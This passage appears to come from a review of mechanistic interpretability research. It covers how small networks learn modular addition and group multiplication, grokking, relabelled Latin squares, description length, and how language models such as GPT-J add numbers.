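By this point, researchers had described several mechanisms that neural networks use for modular addition. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these are all versions of a single strategy, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

By the theorem, if a modulus is the product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders on division by those numbers identify any whole number below the modulus. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. The numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. The numbers that leave 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on. Below 91, only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder on division by a factor of the modulus.

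A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no factors to divide by, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets. Consider a neuron that responds to a wave of frequency 11. If the modulus is 66, the wave repeats every six numbers, and the neuron responds equally to 0, 6, 12, 18 and so on, which form a coset. If the modulus is 67, the wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers. Its values at 0, 6, 12 and 18 are then 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961, so the neuron still treats these numbers almost alike. In general, an approximate coset around a number c is a set of the form

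{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}, modulo n

where n is the modulus and d is the step that changes the wave least, here a step of six. Each neuron narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and the network picks the number on which neurons of different frequencies agree.

This view raises the question of how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues assumed that a network picks m frequencies at random and adds up their cosines. They proved that the right answer then leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

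m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, a 90% probability and δ = 0.1, the formula gives six frequencies, close to the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found. For a modulus a hundred times larger, it gives nine. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n. The exact theorem also never requires more than about log n frequencies, because n has at most about that many factors.

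Experiments supported the prediction. In transformers with either kind of attention, and in MLPs with a trained embedding table, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether or not the modulus was prime. But an MLP with a single hidden layer that received one-hot lists directly learned about n/2 frequencies, all that were available. Adding an embedding table or a second layer cut the number to a handful, and the researchers do not know why.

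This unification mostly concerns the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently. On that view, Zhong and colleagues were right that the mechanisms differ, and the two share a strategy one level of description higher.

The unified account relies on a very permissive definition of an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues had first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus allowed it. With a modulus of 66, networks did favour frequencies that produce exact cosets, but they often learned only one such frequency alongside others that do not. The researchers saw no meaningful difference in how the neurons behaved, so they widened the definition. They acknowledge in their proof that any neuron that computes a simple wave satisfies it, so saying that a neuron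 responds to an approximate coset adds little to saying that it computes a wave. The finding about the number of frequencies has more content, because results from the networks could have contradicted it.

### Discs and doughnuts

Several of the same researchers then made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks are alike in mechanism as well as in strategy. They gathered all the neurons that share a frequency and examined what the group receives as a whole. Before ReLU, the input to each neuron is approximately

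cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the neuron's own shifts for the two numbers. Suppose that the two shifts are equal in every neuron. The inputs to the whole group then depend on just two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, multiplied by two, and over all questions they fill a disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the inputs depend on the sine and cosine of each number separately. The possible inputs then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because each question combines a position on one circle with a position on another.

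A Clock, by contrast, would already have added the angles at this stage, so it would map all pairs with the same sum to the same point on a single circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the neurons' inputs have the form above and the shifts for the two numbers follow the same distribution.

They then checked real networks, including one Clock and one Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had released. Both formed a disc, with two coordinates explaining more than 99% of the variance. Even in the Clock network, neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a Pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, ordinary and constant attention produced almost indistinguishable patterns of shifts. Only an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than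 added together, formed a torus. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

This is a disagreement about what the networks do. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the networks with ordinary attention do not add angles before the MLP layer, and people misread them for more than two years. Their evidence is strong for the point in the network where they looked, but it doesn't explain the differences in output that Zhong and colleagues measured. The two sets of measurements may be compatible, because the correction that Yip and colleagues found shows that a network can use the Pizza algorithm internally and still produce Clock-like logits.

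These tests all used networks that add modulo 59, so the original network, which adds modulo 113, has not been tested in the same way. The claim in the 2023 account most open to doubt is that the network's attention heads help to multiply the waves. All the later accounts of transformers include the circles, the key frequencies and the final formula.

### Readable structure in networks that fail

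These accounts explain networks that already add correctly, but Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, looked for the procedure in networks that do not. Swaroop trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 256 neurons to add two numbers modulo 97, with each number given as a one-hot list. The training used weight decay and 30% of the 9,409 possible questions.

The neurons' input weights again repeated at regular intervals, but the waves were nearly square, jumping between a high and a low value, unlike the smooth curves described in earlier accounts. Square waves appeared only in networks that used ReLU. Swaroop built networks by hand to compare the two shapes. With 256 neurons, the square version answered 98.5% of questions correctly and the smooth version 97.9%, which may be why training favoured the square shape. In nearly all neurons with a clear wave, the shift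 of the output wave equalled the sum of the two input shifts.

Swaroop replaced each neuron's learned weights with ideal waves, square at the input and smooth at the output. An ideal wave is fully described by its shape, frequency and shift, so Swaroop only had to read off each neuron's strongest frequency and three shifts. The table shows accuracy on unseen questions before and after the replacement, averaged over 15 random starts.

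| Network | As trained | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Correct training answers, end of training | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| Correct training answers, on first reaching 99% training accuracy | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| 30% of training answers wrong, end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |

Guessing would score about 1%. The networks in the last two rows had memorised their examples and got almost everything else wrong, but their weights already held most of what a correct procedure needs. Rewriting a network with random weights did no better than guessing, so the ideal waves did not supply the answer by themselves.

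Nanda and colleagues had already seen the rotation circuit grow for thousands of epochs before accuracy on unseen questions rose. Swaroop's result goes further, because the networks trained on wrong answers never generalized. Success on unseen questions is therefore not what makes a network's weights readable. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens a procedure already present.

When Swaroop replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the trained networks answered 99.6% of unseen questions correctly, but their rewritten versions scored only 0.8%. The recipe for reading these networks was wrong because their rule for the shifts holds only up to half a turn. A network can therefore succeed with a procedure that the available method can't recover, and it can also fail even though its procedure is readable.

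The pressures of training may still explain the structure. Weight decay acted on all these networks from the start, and even the noisy data contained 70% correct answers, so a general rule could explain more of the examples than any other short description. The experiment separates the pressure to generalize from success at generalizing. It also depended on hindsight, since Swaroop knew to look for one frequency and three shifts per neuron because others had already worked out successful networks. The study covers one task and one simple type of network, so it leaves open whether failing networks of other kinds have comparable structure.

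### Networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is an unusually tidy task, since the order of the two numbers doesn't matter and the numbers fit round a circle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tried to extend the Fourier account to permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of items. Five items have 120 permutations. The network receives two permutations and has to name the one that has the same effect as carrying out both in succession. Order matters here, because swapping two cards and then moving the top one to the bottom can give a different result from doing these things in the opposite order. Permutations and the numbers modulo p both form groups, which are sets whose members combine in pairs to give another member and can each be undone.

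Their explanation relies on group representations. A representation assigns each member of a group a square table of numbers, called a matrix, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of the member they combine to form. The simplest useful representation for permutations assigns a single number, which is 1 if an even number of swaps produces the permutation and −1 if an odd number does. Another, the standard representation, uses four-by-four matrices.

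Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works in three steps. It looks up the matrices of the two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer c:

score of c = trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ(a) is the matrix of a, c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the correct answer, undoing it returns everything to its place, so the trace is largest. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations and the formula becomes 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Fourier account is a special case of this one.

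In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the two representations just described explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When they kept only that part of the logits, the loss fell by 70%. Other networks used other representations, depending on their random starting weights. They took this as support for a weak form of universality, in which networks share a principle but implement it with different circuits.

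Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found that before ReLU most neurons took only a few values, and that each value belonged to a coset, such as the set of all permutations that move item 1 to place 5. A coset is the set obtained by combining one permutation with every member of a smaller group inside the full group of permutations.

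Their account of a typical neuron needs no matrices. When five cards are shuffled twice, the top card ends up at the bottom only if the first shuffle moves it to the place whose card the second shuffle moves to the bottom. The neuron gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the value of the place where the first shuffle puts the top card, and subtracts the value of the place from which the second shuffle fills the bottom. If the places match, the total is zero and so is the neuron's output. A positive total means that the top card does not end up at the bottom. A negative total means the same, but ReLU turns it into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Enough neurons of this kind, for different cards and places, identify the combined shuffle.

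Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with a function that makes negative totals positive reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, as would be expected if ReLU discards useful information in negative totals. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, apart from the single numbers 1 and −1. They explained the match between the logits and the traces as a by-product of counting the cosets that two permutations share, which gives a similar result.

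### Explanations that can prove something

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had measured real properties of the neurons without working out how the neurons fit together. Their own explanation starts from geometry. The four corners of a tetrahedron are all the same distance apart, and in four dimensions it is possible to place five points in this way. The matrices of the standard representation move those five points around exactly as the permutations move the five items. Wu and colleagues found such sets of points in the networks' weights, with at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points. The circuit scores a possible answer z to the inputs x and y as follows:

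score of z = −Σ (p · Mq) · ReLU[v · p − v · q], summed over all pairs of points p and q

M is the matrix of x⁻¹zy⁻¹, v is a fixed direction, and the dot is a product that is largest when two points coincide. If z is correct, M leaves every point in place. The product p · Mq is then largest when p and q are the same point, but the ReLU term is zero in those cases, so the correct answer avoids the heaviest penalties. A wrong answer moves some point onto a different one and is penalized for it.

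This account includes both earlier ones, because the points move according to a representation and the permutations that send a given point to the same place form a coset. It also explains why networks learn one of two representations of these permutations much more often than the other, even though both use matrices of the same size. The more common one needs a set of five points and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons. Simplicity here seems to depend on how many neurons a circuit takes, which comparing the matrices would not reveal. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, by He, Wang and colleagues, has since analysed the training process and also describes it in terms of group representations.

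Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by how much each one helps to prove about a network. Running a network on all 14,400 questions proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but a good explanation should make a shorter proof possible. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network, then calculates the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong ones. It also calculates how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right on that question. The program never overstates a network's accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong, because a wrong explanation only makes the possible difference too large to prove anything.

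The proof is short because a symmetry in the points account gives the idealised network the same lead on every question, so the program has to run that network only once. Across 100 trained networks, the calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running each network on every question. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but gave no guarantee for about half. The coset account gave no guarantee for any of the networks.

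A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one because turning an explanation into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues accept that theirs may have been too pessimistic about the coset account. But they also found a weakness in the tests that had supported it. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be correct, the results went in the same direction. Such interventions are better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them.

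The two earlier teams in the permutation dispute made compatible observations, since every network that Wu and colleagues examined had the properties both teams reported. But their claims about mechanism conflicted, because the network either multiplies full matrices or it doesn't. The later evidence on that question favours Stander and colleagues.

The remaining half of the networks is a more serious problem for the idea that good solutions are readable. They answered the questions as accurately as the others, but in most of them Wu and colleagues saw the weights depart from the points account. In some, certain pairs of points had no neuron. In others, the direction v varied from neuron to neuron, and these networks had larger weights and a higher loss than those in which it stayed fixed. So among these permutation networks, the solutions that were simpler, as measured by weight size, were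 also the ones people could explain, but training with the same settings did not always find them.

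## Relabelled addition tables and what a network counts as simple

In the permutation networks, the solutions that weight decay favours were also easier for people to explain. Whether to expect this elsewhere depends on which solutions can be implemented with small weights.

### Why small weights favour waves

The margin on a question is the logit of the right answer minus the highest wrong logit. A network's margin is its smallest margin on any question. Doubling every weight raises the margin without improving the solution, so margins are comparable only between networks whose weights have the same total size. A maximum-margin network has the largest margin possible for that size. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) equivalently describes it as the network that reaches a given margin with the smallest weights. Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that, as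 the penalty on the weights approaches zero, the margin of the best-scoring network approaches this maximum.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out what maximum-margin networks look like for modular addition. They studied an MLP with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. Each neuron has three lists of weights, u for the first number, v for the second and w for the answers, and adds (u(a) + v(b))² · w(c) to the logit of answer c. On average over all questions, its contribution to the margin is proportional to

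Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), summed over all frequencies j except 0

where û(j) gives the strength and shift of the wave of frequency j in the list u. Each term multiplies three strengths, while the limit on the weights applies to the squares of the strengths. Suppose a neuron contributes 1 when it uses its whole allowance on one frequency. If it divides the allowance equally between two, each strength falls to √½ of its former value and each product to (√½)³, or about 0.35. Together the two frequencies contribute only 0.71. With s frequencies the contribution falls to 1/√s, so a single pure wave is best.

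Morwani and colleagues proved that every maximum-margin network for the full table consists of such waves if it has at least 4(p − 1) neurons. In each neuron, all three lists are cosines of the same frequency, and the shift of the output wave is the sum of the two input shifts. They also constructed a network that fits the whole table without concentrating on a few frequencies, but its margin is lower. When they trained networks with a small penalty, the margin approached the predicted value and almost every neuron ended with a single frequency.

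The theorem applies only to networks that have squared activations, a special penalty on the sum of the cubes of the neurons' sizes, and training data that includes every question. It therefore explains which solution small weights favour, but not why a network succeeds on unseen questions. In networks with ReLU and the usual penalty, about 90% of a typical neuron's strength lay in one frequency. The theorem also predicts that a network will use every available frequency. For addition modulo 113 that would be 56, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five. The prediction is much closer to what McCracken and colleagues found in single-layer MLPs, which used about n/2 frequencies for addition modulo n.

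### When memorising takes smaller weights

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, considered how a network comes to answer unseen questions correctly. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Training raises logits to reduce the error while weight decay holds the weights down, so the more efficient circuit gradually takes over. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, because it has to store every new example, whereas a circuit that adds correctly needs no change. So there should be a critical training set size at which the two are equally efficient. Above that size the general circuit takes over, and if it also forms more slowly than the memorising one, the network groks.

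This account led to the surprising prediction that a network can lose a general procedure it has already learned, and Varma and colleagues confirmed it on addition modulo 113. They trained a network on the full table until it had learned the procedure, then continued training on a small part of the table. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining questions fell from 100% to almost zero. They named this ungrokking. As predicted, the threshold didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. They also trained 200 networks on slightly more examples than their estimate of the threshold, and at least six settled at middling accuracy.

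In ungrokking, the network replaced a procedure that people can follow with a list of memorised answers. The same simplicity pressure can produce the readable circuit or remove it, depending on how much training data there is.

Varma and colleagues' explanation relies on weight decay, but Prieto and colleagues later showed that networks can grok this same task without it. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged that their account was incomplete, and suspected that the training method has an effect similar to weight decay's.

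### How one frequency wins in each neuron

Neither result describes how training gets from random weights to waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows this process in an MLP with 512 neurons, trained without weight decay on all 529 questions in addition modulo 23.

At the start, each neuron's random weights are a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. If the weights are small enough, each frequency grows almost independently of the others. Its growth depends on its initial strength and on how close the shift of its output wave is to twice the shift of its input wave. Yip and colleagues had found this doubling in trained networks. The growth feeds on itself, so a small advantage in the random starting weights is enough for one frequency to dominate the neuron. In later work, He and colleagues saw the same concentration on one frequency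 in networks that add several remainders at once.

In a separate experiment, they withheld a quarter of the questions and used weight decay. The same competition produced only rough waves, and the network memorised its examples. Weight decay then removed the leftover frequencies, and accuracy on unseen questions jumped. So weight decay was needed to clean up the waves when data was missing, but waves formed without it when the network saw the full table.

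*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis assumes waves are the right components, because it splits the weights into waves from the outset. The paper tries to derive the components from the training examples instead. Its objection points to something odd about the whole account, since a list of weights looks like a wave only if the numbers are in the right order, and a network with one-hot inputs can get that order only from the table of answers.

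### Scrambled addition modulo 97

In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the usual order of the numbers is useless. They shuffled the labels of the first number, the second number and the answer in the addition table modulo 97, using a different shuffle for each. In the new table, 50 and 80 might give 6, and 50 and 81 might give 71. The table is still a Latin square, meaning that every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column, as in a sudoku.

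One way to measure the complexity of such a table is to write it as a polynomial modulo 97. Every table has exactly one polynomial in a and b with powers of each variable up to 96. For ordinary addition, this is a + b, which has two terms and degree 1. For one of the scrambled tables, it had 9,118 of the 9,409 possible terms and degree 190.

Gu and colleagues made ten scrambled tables and trained three networks on 30% of the entries in each. As controls, they trained three networks on each of eight Latin squares assembled from random matchings.

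| Table | Terms in polynomial | Degree | Runs | Median accuracy on unseen entries | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled addition | 9,108–9,134 | 190 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.969–1.000 |
| Random-matching control | 9,107–9,127 | 190 | 24 | 0.0005 | 0–0.0014 |

All the networks fitted their training entries. On the controls, they scored below the 0.01 or so expected from guessing. This is possible because any answer that already appears in the same row or column of a Latin square is wrong. The number of terms and the degree are almost identical for the two kinds of table, so neither measure could have been used to predict which tables a network would complete.

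### Why relabelling costs nothing

A table with three numbers shows why the shuffles did not matter. Each entry below lists the answers when the second number is 0, 1 and then 2.

| First number | Addition modulo 3 | After swapping first numbers 0 and 1 | After also swapping answers 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 2 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |

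A small hand-built network can compute the original table. It places the numbers 0, 1 and 2 on a circle of radius 1, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and adds the coordinates of the two input points. It then measures how far the sum extends, in either direction, along three axes at the same angles. Each axis needs two ReLU neurons, one for each direction. Each answer is connected to one axis, and its logit is the distance measured along that axis.

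For 1 + 1, both points lie at 120°, so their sum reaches 2 along the 120° axis and 1 along the others. The 120° axis belongs to answer 2, so that answer has the largest value. For 0 + 1, the sum points to 60°, directly opposite 240°. It reaches 1 along the 240° axis, which belongs to answer 1, and ½ along the others.

The squares of this network's weights add up to 18. The six input points, three for each number, contribute 6. The six neurons' input weights contribute another 6, and so do their six connections to the answers. To convert the network to the relabelled table, one only has to move some rows of weights:

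| Weights belonging to | Original network | Relabelled network |
|---|---|---|
| First number 0 | point at 0° | point at 120° |
| First number 1 | point at 120° | point at 0° |
| First number 2 | point at 240° | point at 240° |
| Answer 0 | 0° axis | 120° axis |
| Answer 1 | 240° axis | 240° axis |
| Answer 2 | 120° axis | 0° axis |

The neurons and the points for the second number stay the same. In the relabelled table, 0 and 2 should give 2. The new network adds the points at 120° and 240°, and the sum points to 180°, which is backwards along the 0° axis. That axis now represents answer 2, so the network is correct. The squares of the weights still add up to 18, because relabelling only moves the weights.

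The conversion also works in reverse. If a network with smaller weights fit the relabelled table, moving the rows back would give an equally small network for addition, so the smallest weights that can fit each table are the same size. Gu and colleagues proved this for tables of any size, including when the network sees only some of the entries.

The same reasoning applies to the course of training. As long as the random starting weights are drawn the same way for every symbol, each run on the addition table has an equally likely counterpart on the scrambled one. The success of the 30 runs was therefore expected. The controls are more informative, because they show that these networks don't generalize on just any Latin square. The argument depends on one-hot inputs and would fail for a network that received each number as a quantity or a string of digits.

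Every relabelled table with three numbers still has a short formula (here, a − b + 1), but hardly any relabelled table with 97 numbers does.

### Which tables can be completed

Gu and colleagues also proved two theorems about which tables networks with small weights can complete. They considered the networks with the smallest weights among those that answer the visible entries correctly with a margin of at least 1. There may be several such networks, and they may disagree about the hidden entries.

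One theorem covers abelian groups, such as modular addition, in which the order of combining two members doesn't matter. If the visible entries are a random sample and make up a fixed share of the table, then as the table grows, it becomes almost certain that every smallest-weight network gets nearly all the hidden entries right. The proof begins with a low-weight network that computes the whole table by the Fourier procedure, using roughly log q frequencies for q symbols. The smallest-weight networks can have no more weight than this one. Low-weight networks can make only a limited variety of mistakes, and a random sample is very likely to expose any pattern of mistakes that covers a fixed share of the table. Simplicity leads to generalization here because there are few low-weight networks, not because those networks are intelligible.

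The other theorem concerns Latin squares chosen uniformly at random. As the table grows, the probability that a learner reaches any fixed level of accuracy from the visible entries alone falls to zero. This holds for any learner, including people and networks, because too many different squares are consistent with those entries.

Both theorems describe a limit, and the bound for random squares can be uninformative at practical sizes. With 30% of the entries visible, it rules out 50% accuracy only for tables with more than about 2,200 symbols. The control tables were also not uniformly random squares. The theorem on abelian groups covers networks with a single hidden layer, and its proof doesn't extend to deeper ones. The theorem also concerns idealised endpoints that actual training may not reach.

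It also leaves open what happens with groups in which order matters. In an experiment with 64 symbols, networks trained on one such group, the rotations and reflections of a polygon, reached a median accuracy of 0.87. In another table, each answer combined a two-way part that followed addition with a random 32-way part. Networks still learned the regular part, getting it right on 98% of unseen entries, but they got the whole answer right on only 0.3%.

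### What it costs to find the labels

When people add, they use facts about the labels that this measure of simplicity ignores, such as that 81 comes after 80 and that 50 is a round number. Shuffling the labels removes these cues but doesn't change how small the weights can be. Favouring small weights therefore doesn't lead a network towards what people find simple, even when it makes the network generalize.

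Relabelling would also have hidden the periodic pattern in the activations that led Nanda to the rotation procedure, because that pattern shows only when the numbers are in their usual order. A plot of the weights of a network trained on scrambled labels, against the labels 0 to 96, would look like noise. A Fourier transform over those labels would spread each wave across many frequencies.

A defender of readability can reply that the scrambled network is as readable as the original once somebody finds the right order for the symbols. After the symbols are renamed, the waves reappear and the same explanation applies. On this view, the algorithm was always clear and the reader just didn't know the order.

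The reply is good for scrambled addition because the codebook is easy to recover. A reader can compare any two rows of the table and note which answer is below which. In the relabelled table modulo 3, the first two rows are 1, 0, 2 and 2, 1, 0. Below 1 is 2, below 2 is 0, and below 0 is 1, which gives the chain 1, 2, 0. In a table modulo 97, moving from one chosen row to the other always adds the same hidden amount, so the chain runs through all 97 answers in an order that makes them add like ordinary numbers modulo 97. The orders of the two inputs follow from any row and column. This takes a few hundred lookups, whereas the number of possible orders for 97 symbols has 152 digits. The trained network can fill in any missing entries.

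But the trick works because the reader suspects that the table hides addition. A reader who expected a different structure would need a different trick, and there may be none for a structure that nobody has described. The difficulty of working out the codebook therefore depends on how much the reader already knows about the underlying structure.

### Translation and description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The standard answer to Sterkenburg and colleagues' point that such lengths depend on the language is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

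|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program in language U that outputs x. The proof relies on the fact that a program written in V also runs in U if an interpreter for V is put in front of it, which adds the same length to every program. The constant is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, one for each direction.

Scrambled addition both supports this answer and shows its weakness. It is ordinary addition with three shuffles of 97 symbols, which take about 1,500 bits to write down, less than 200 characters of ordinary text. Gu and colleagues' lower bound on the number of Latin squares implies that most squares of this size need about 35,000 bits or more. By this measure, scrambled addition is much closer to ordinary addition than to a typical random square. The networks' results fit that ranking, but the table looks random to a person.

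However, the constant is the length of the translator, which may contain everything the reader finds hard. The constant becomes negligible as objects get longer, but a person trying to understand one particular network needs the whole translator. The theorem guarantees only that a translator exists between two known languages. A reader of a trained network has to discover which language it is in, and no general procedure can find the shortest program for every object.

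Practical estimates of description length also depend on a choice of language. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, sorted the weights of a 48-layer transformer into four levels and cut the resulting tables into 4 × 4 blocks. They gave lower scores to blocks that very small computer programs generate more readily. The total score fell sharply as the network began to generalize on arithmetic modulo 97. This is evidence that the weights became more regular, but the score depends partly on which rows are adjacent. Reordering the rows of the embedding table, along with their labels, would change its blocks without making the network's task harder.

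### The shortest program for the sign function

Human programming offers an older example of how short code can be hard to read. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that searches for the shortest machine code for a given function. It tries every single instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until it finds one that gives the right outputs.

One of its targets was the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. Most programmers would compare the number with zero and jump to a different instruction in each case. Massalin reported that this typically took eight instructions on the Motorola 68020 processor, and that clever programmers could manage with six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction program with no comparisons or jumps.

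The program uses two storage locations (registers) and the carry, a bit that the processor sets when a result overflows. One register holds the input x, and the other, d, will hold the answer.

| Instruction | What to watch | x negative | x zero | x positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add x to itself | carry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract d and the carry from d | d | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract x and the carry from zero | carry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
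| Add d and the carry to d | d | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The doubling in the first line matters only because it moves the sign of x into the carry. Massalin called the logic "really convoluted" and then explained it line by line in a single paragraph. So the program is hard to invent and hard to read unaided, but people can follow it with an explanation. The length of the shortest program also depends on the machine, since three instructions are enough on the Intel 8086.

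Massalin used the superoptimizer mainly for small pieces of code and kept the overall structure of a program in a form that people could maintain. The same short sequences kept turning up in the search results, such as the doubling and subtraction that extract a number's sign. Massalin hoped to compile a list of them, and a programmer who had learned that list would already have part of the translator.

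## How language models add ordinary numbers

The small networks that learned modular addition received symbols with no digits, order or size. Language models learn from human-written text, which is full of decimal numbers in prices, dates and sums. Their training rewards predicting the next piece of text, not adding in any particular way, but the decimal notation in that text might lead them to a procedure closer to the human one.

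A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or other short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Many models have a separate token for every whole number up to some limit. Such a model receives 36 as a single token, which does not itself indicate that the number is written with a 3 and a 6.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three mid-sized language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B answered 98.0% correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

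They then looked at how GPT-J represents single numbers. A Fourier transform of its activations for the numbers 0 to 360 showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For the numbers 0 to 99, the activations also had a component that grew roughly in a straight line. A point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled each number as a generalized helix, with one line and several circles:

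a → a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The period, T, is how much a number must increase to return to the same point on the circle. The period-2 circle separates odd numbers from even, and the period-10 circle gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people count in base 10.

A pattern in the activations may play no part in the answer, so the researchers tested the helix by activation patching, which means replacing activations in one run of a network with values from elsewhere. They changed the first number in a sum and ran GPT-J on the result. They then replaced the activations for that number with the helix's values for the original one, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. It rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the model's real activations, and 3.09 with a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers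 in a random order had no such effect. The helix did less well on other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where it raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activations.

In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the end of the question. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this procedure as the Clock, which adds angles, but they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. Their identification is therefore uncertain, because Yip and colleagues had found a small network that produced logits like the Clock's by a different method.

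The helix explains much of GPT-J's behaviour. With only 1% of its MLP neurons active and the others fixed at their average values, the model still completed 80% of the sums. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted lines and waves, the model kept about 75% of that performance. By comparison, the formula for addition modulo 113 gave the correct answer almost every time.

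### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a study of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They argued that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each apply to some questions, rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

The researchers examined individual neurons in Llama3-8B. One neuron became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of answers in that range. Others became active when the first number was even, or when the result left a particular remainder after division by some number. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of the model's arithmetic,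 and the researchers could match 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule.

Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the questions it applied to by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the question brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training examined. The rules had accumulated gradually, with no sudden change like the one in grokking.

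The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even results follows a wave of period 2, and one that responds to a range of results could follow a much slower wave. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such waves but consider them only part of the mechanism. They also studied all four arithmetic operations, and the helix works best for addition. The accounts still disagree about how the mechanism is organised. In the helix account, the layers build up the sum and then read it out, whereas in the bag-of-heuristics account, the rules are independent of one another.

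Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. In one test, they ran a model on 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the activations of the units group with those from a run on 261 + 512, which is 773. The model answered 573, so only the last digit changed. They suggest that many heuristic neurons are parts of these digit circuits. For example, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group.

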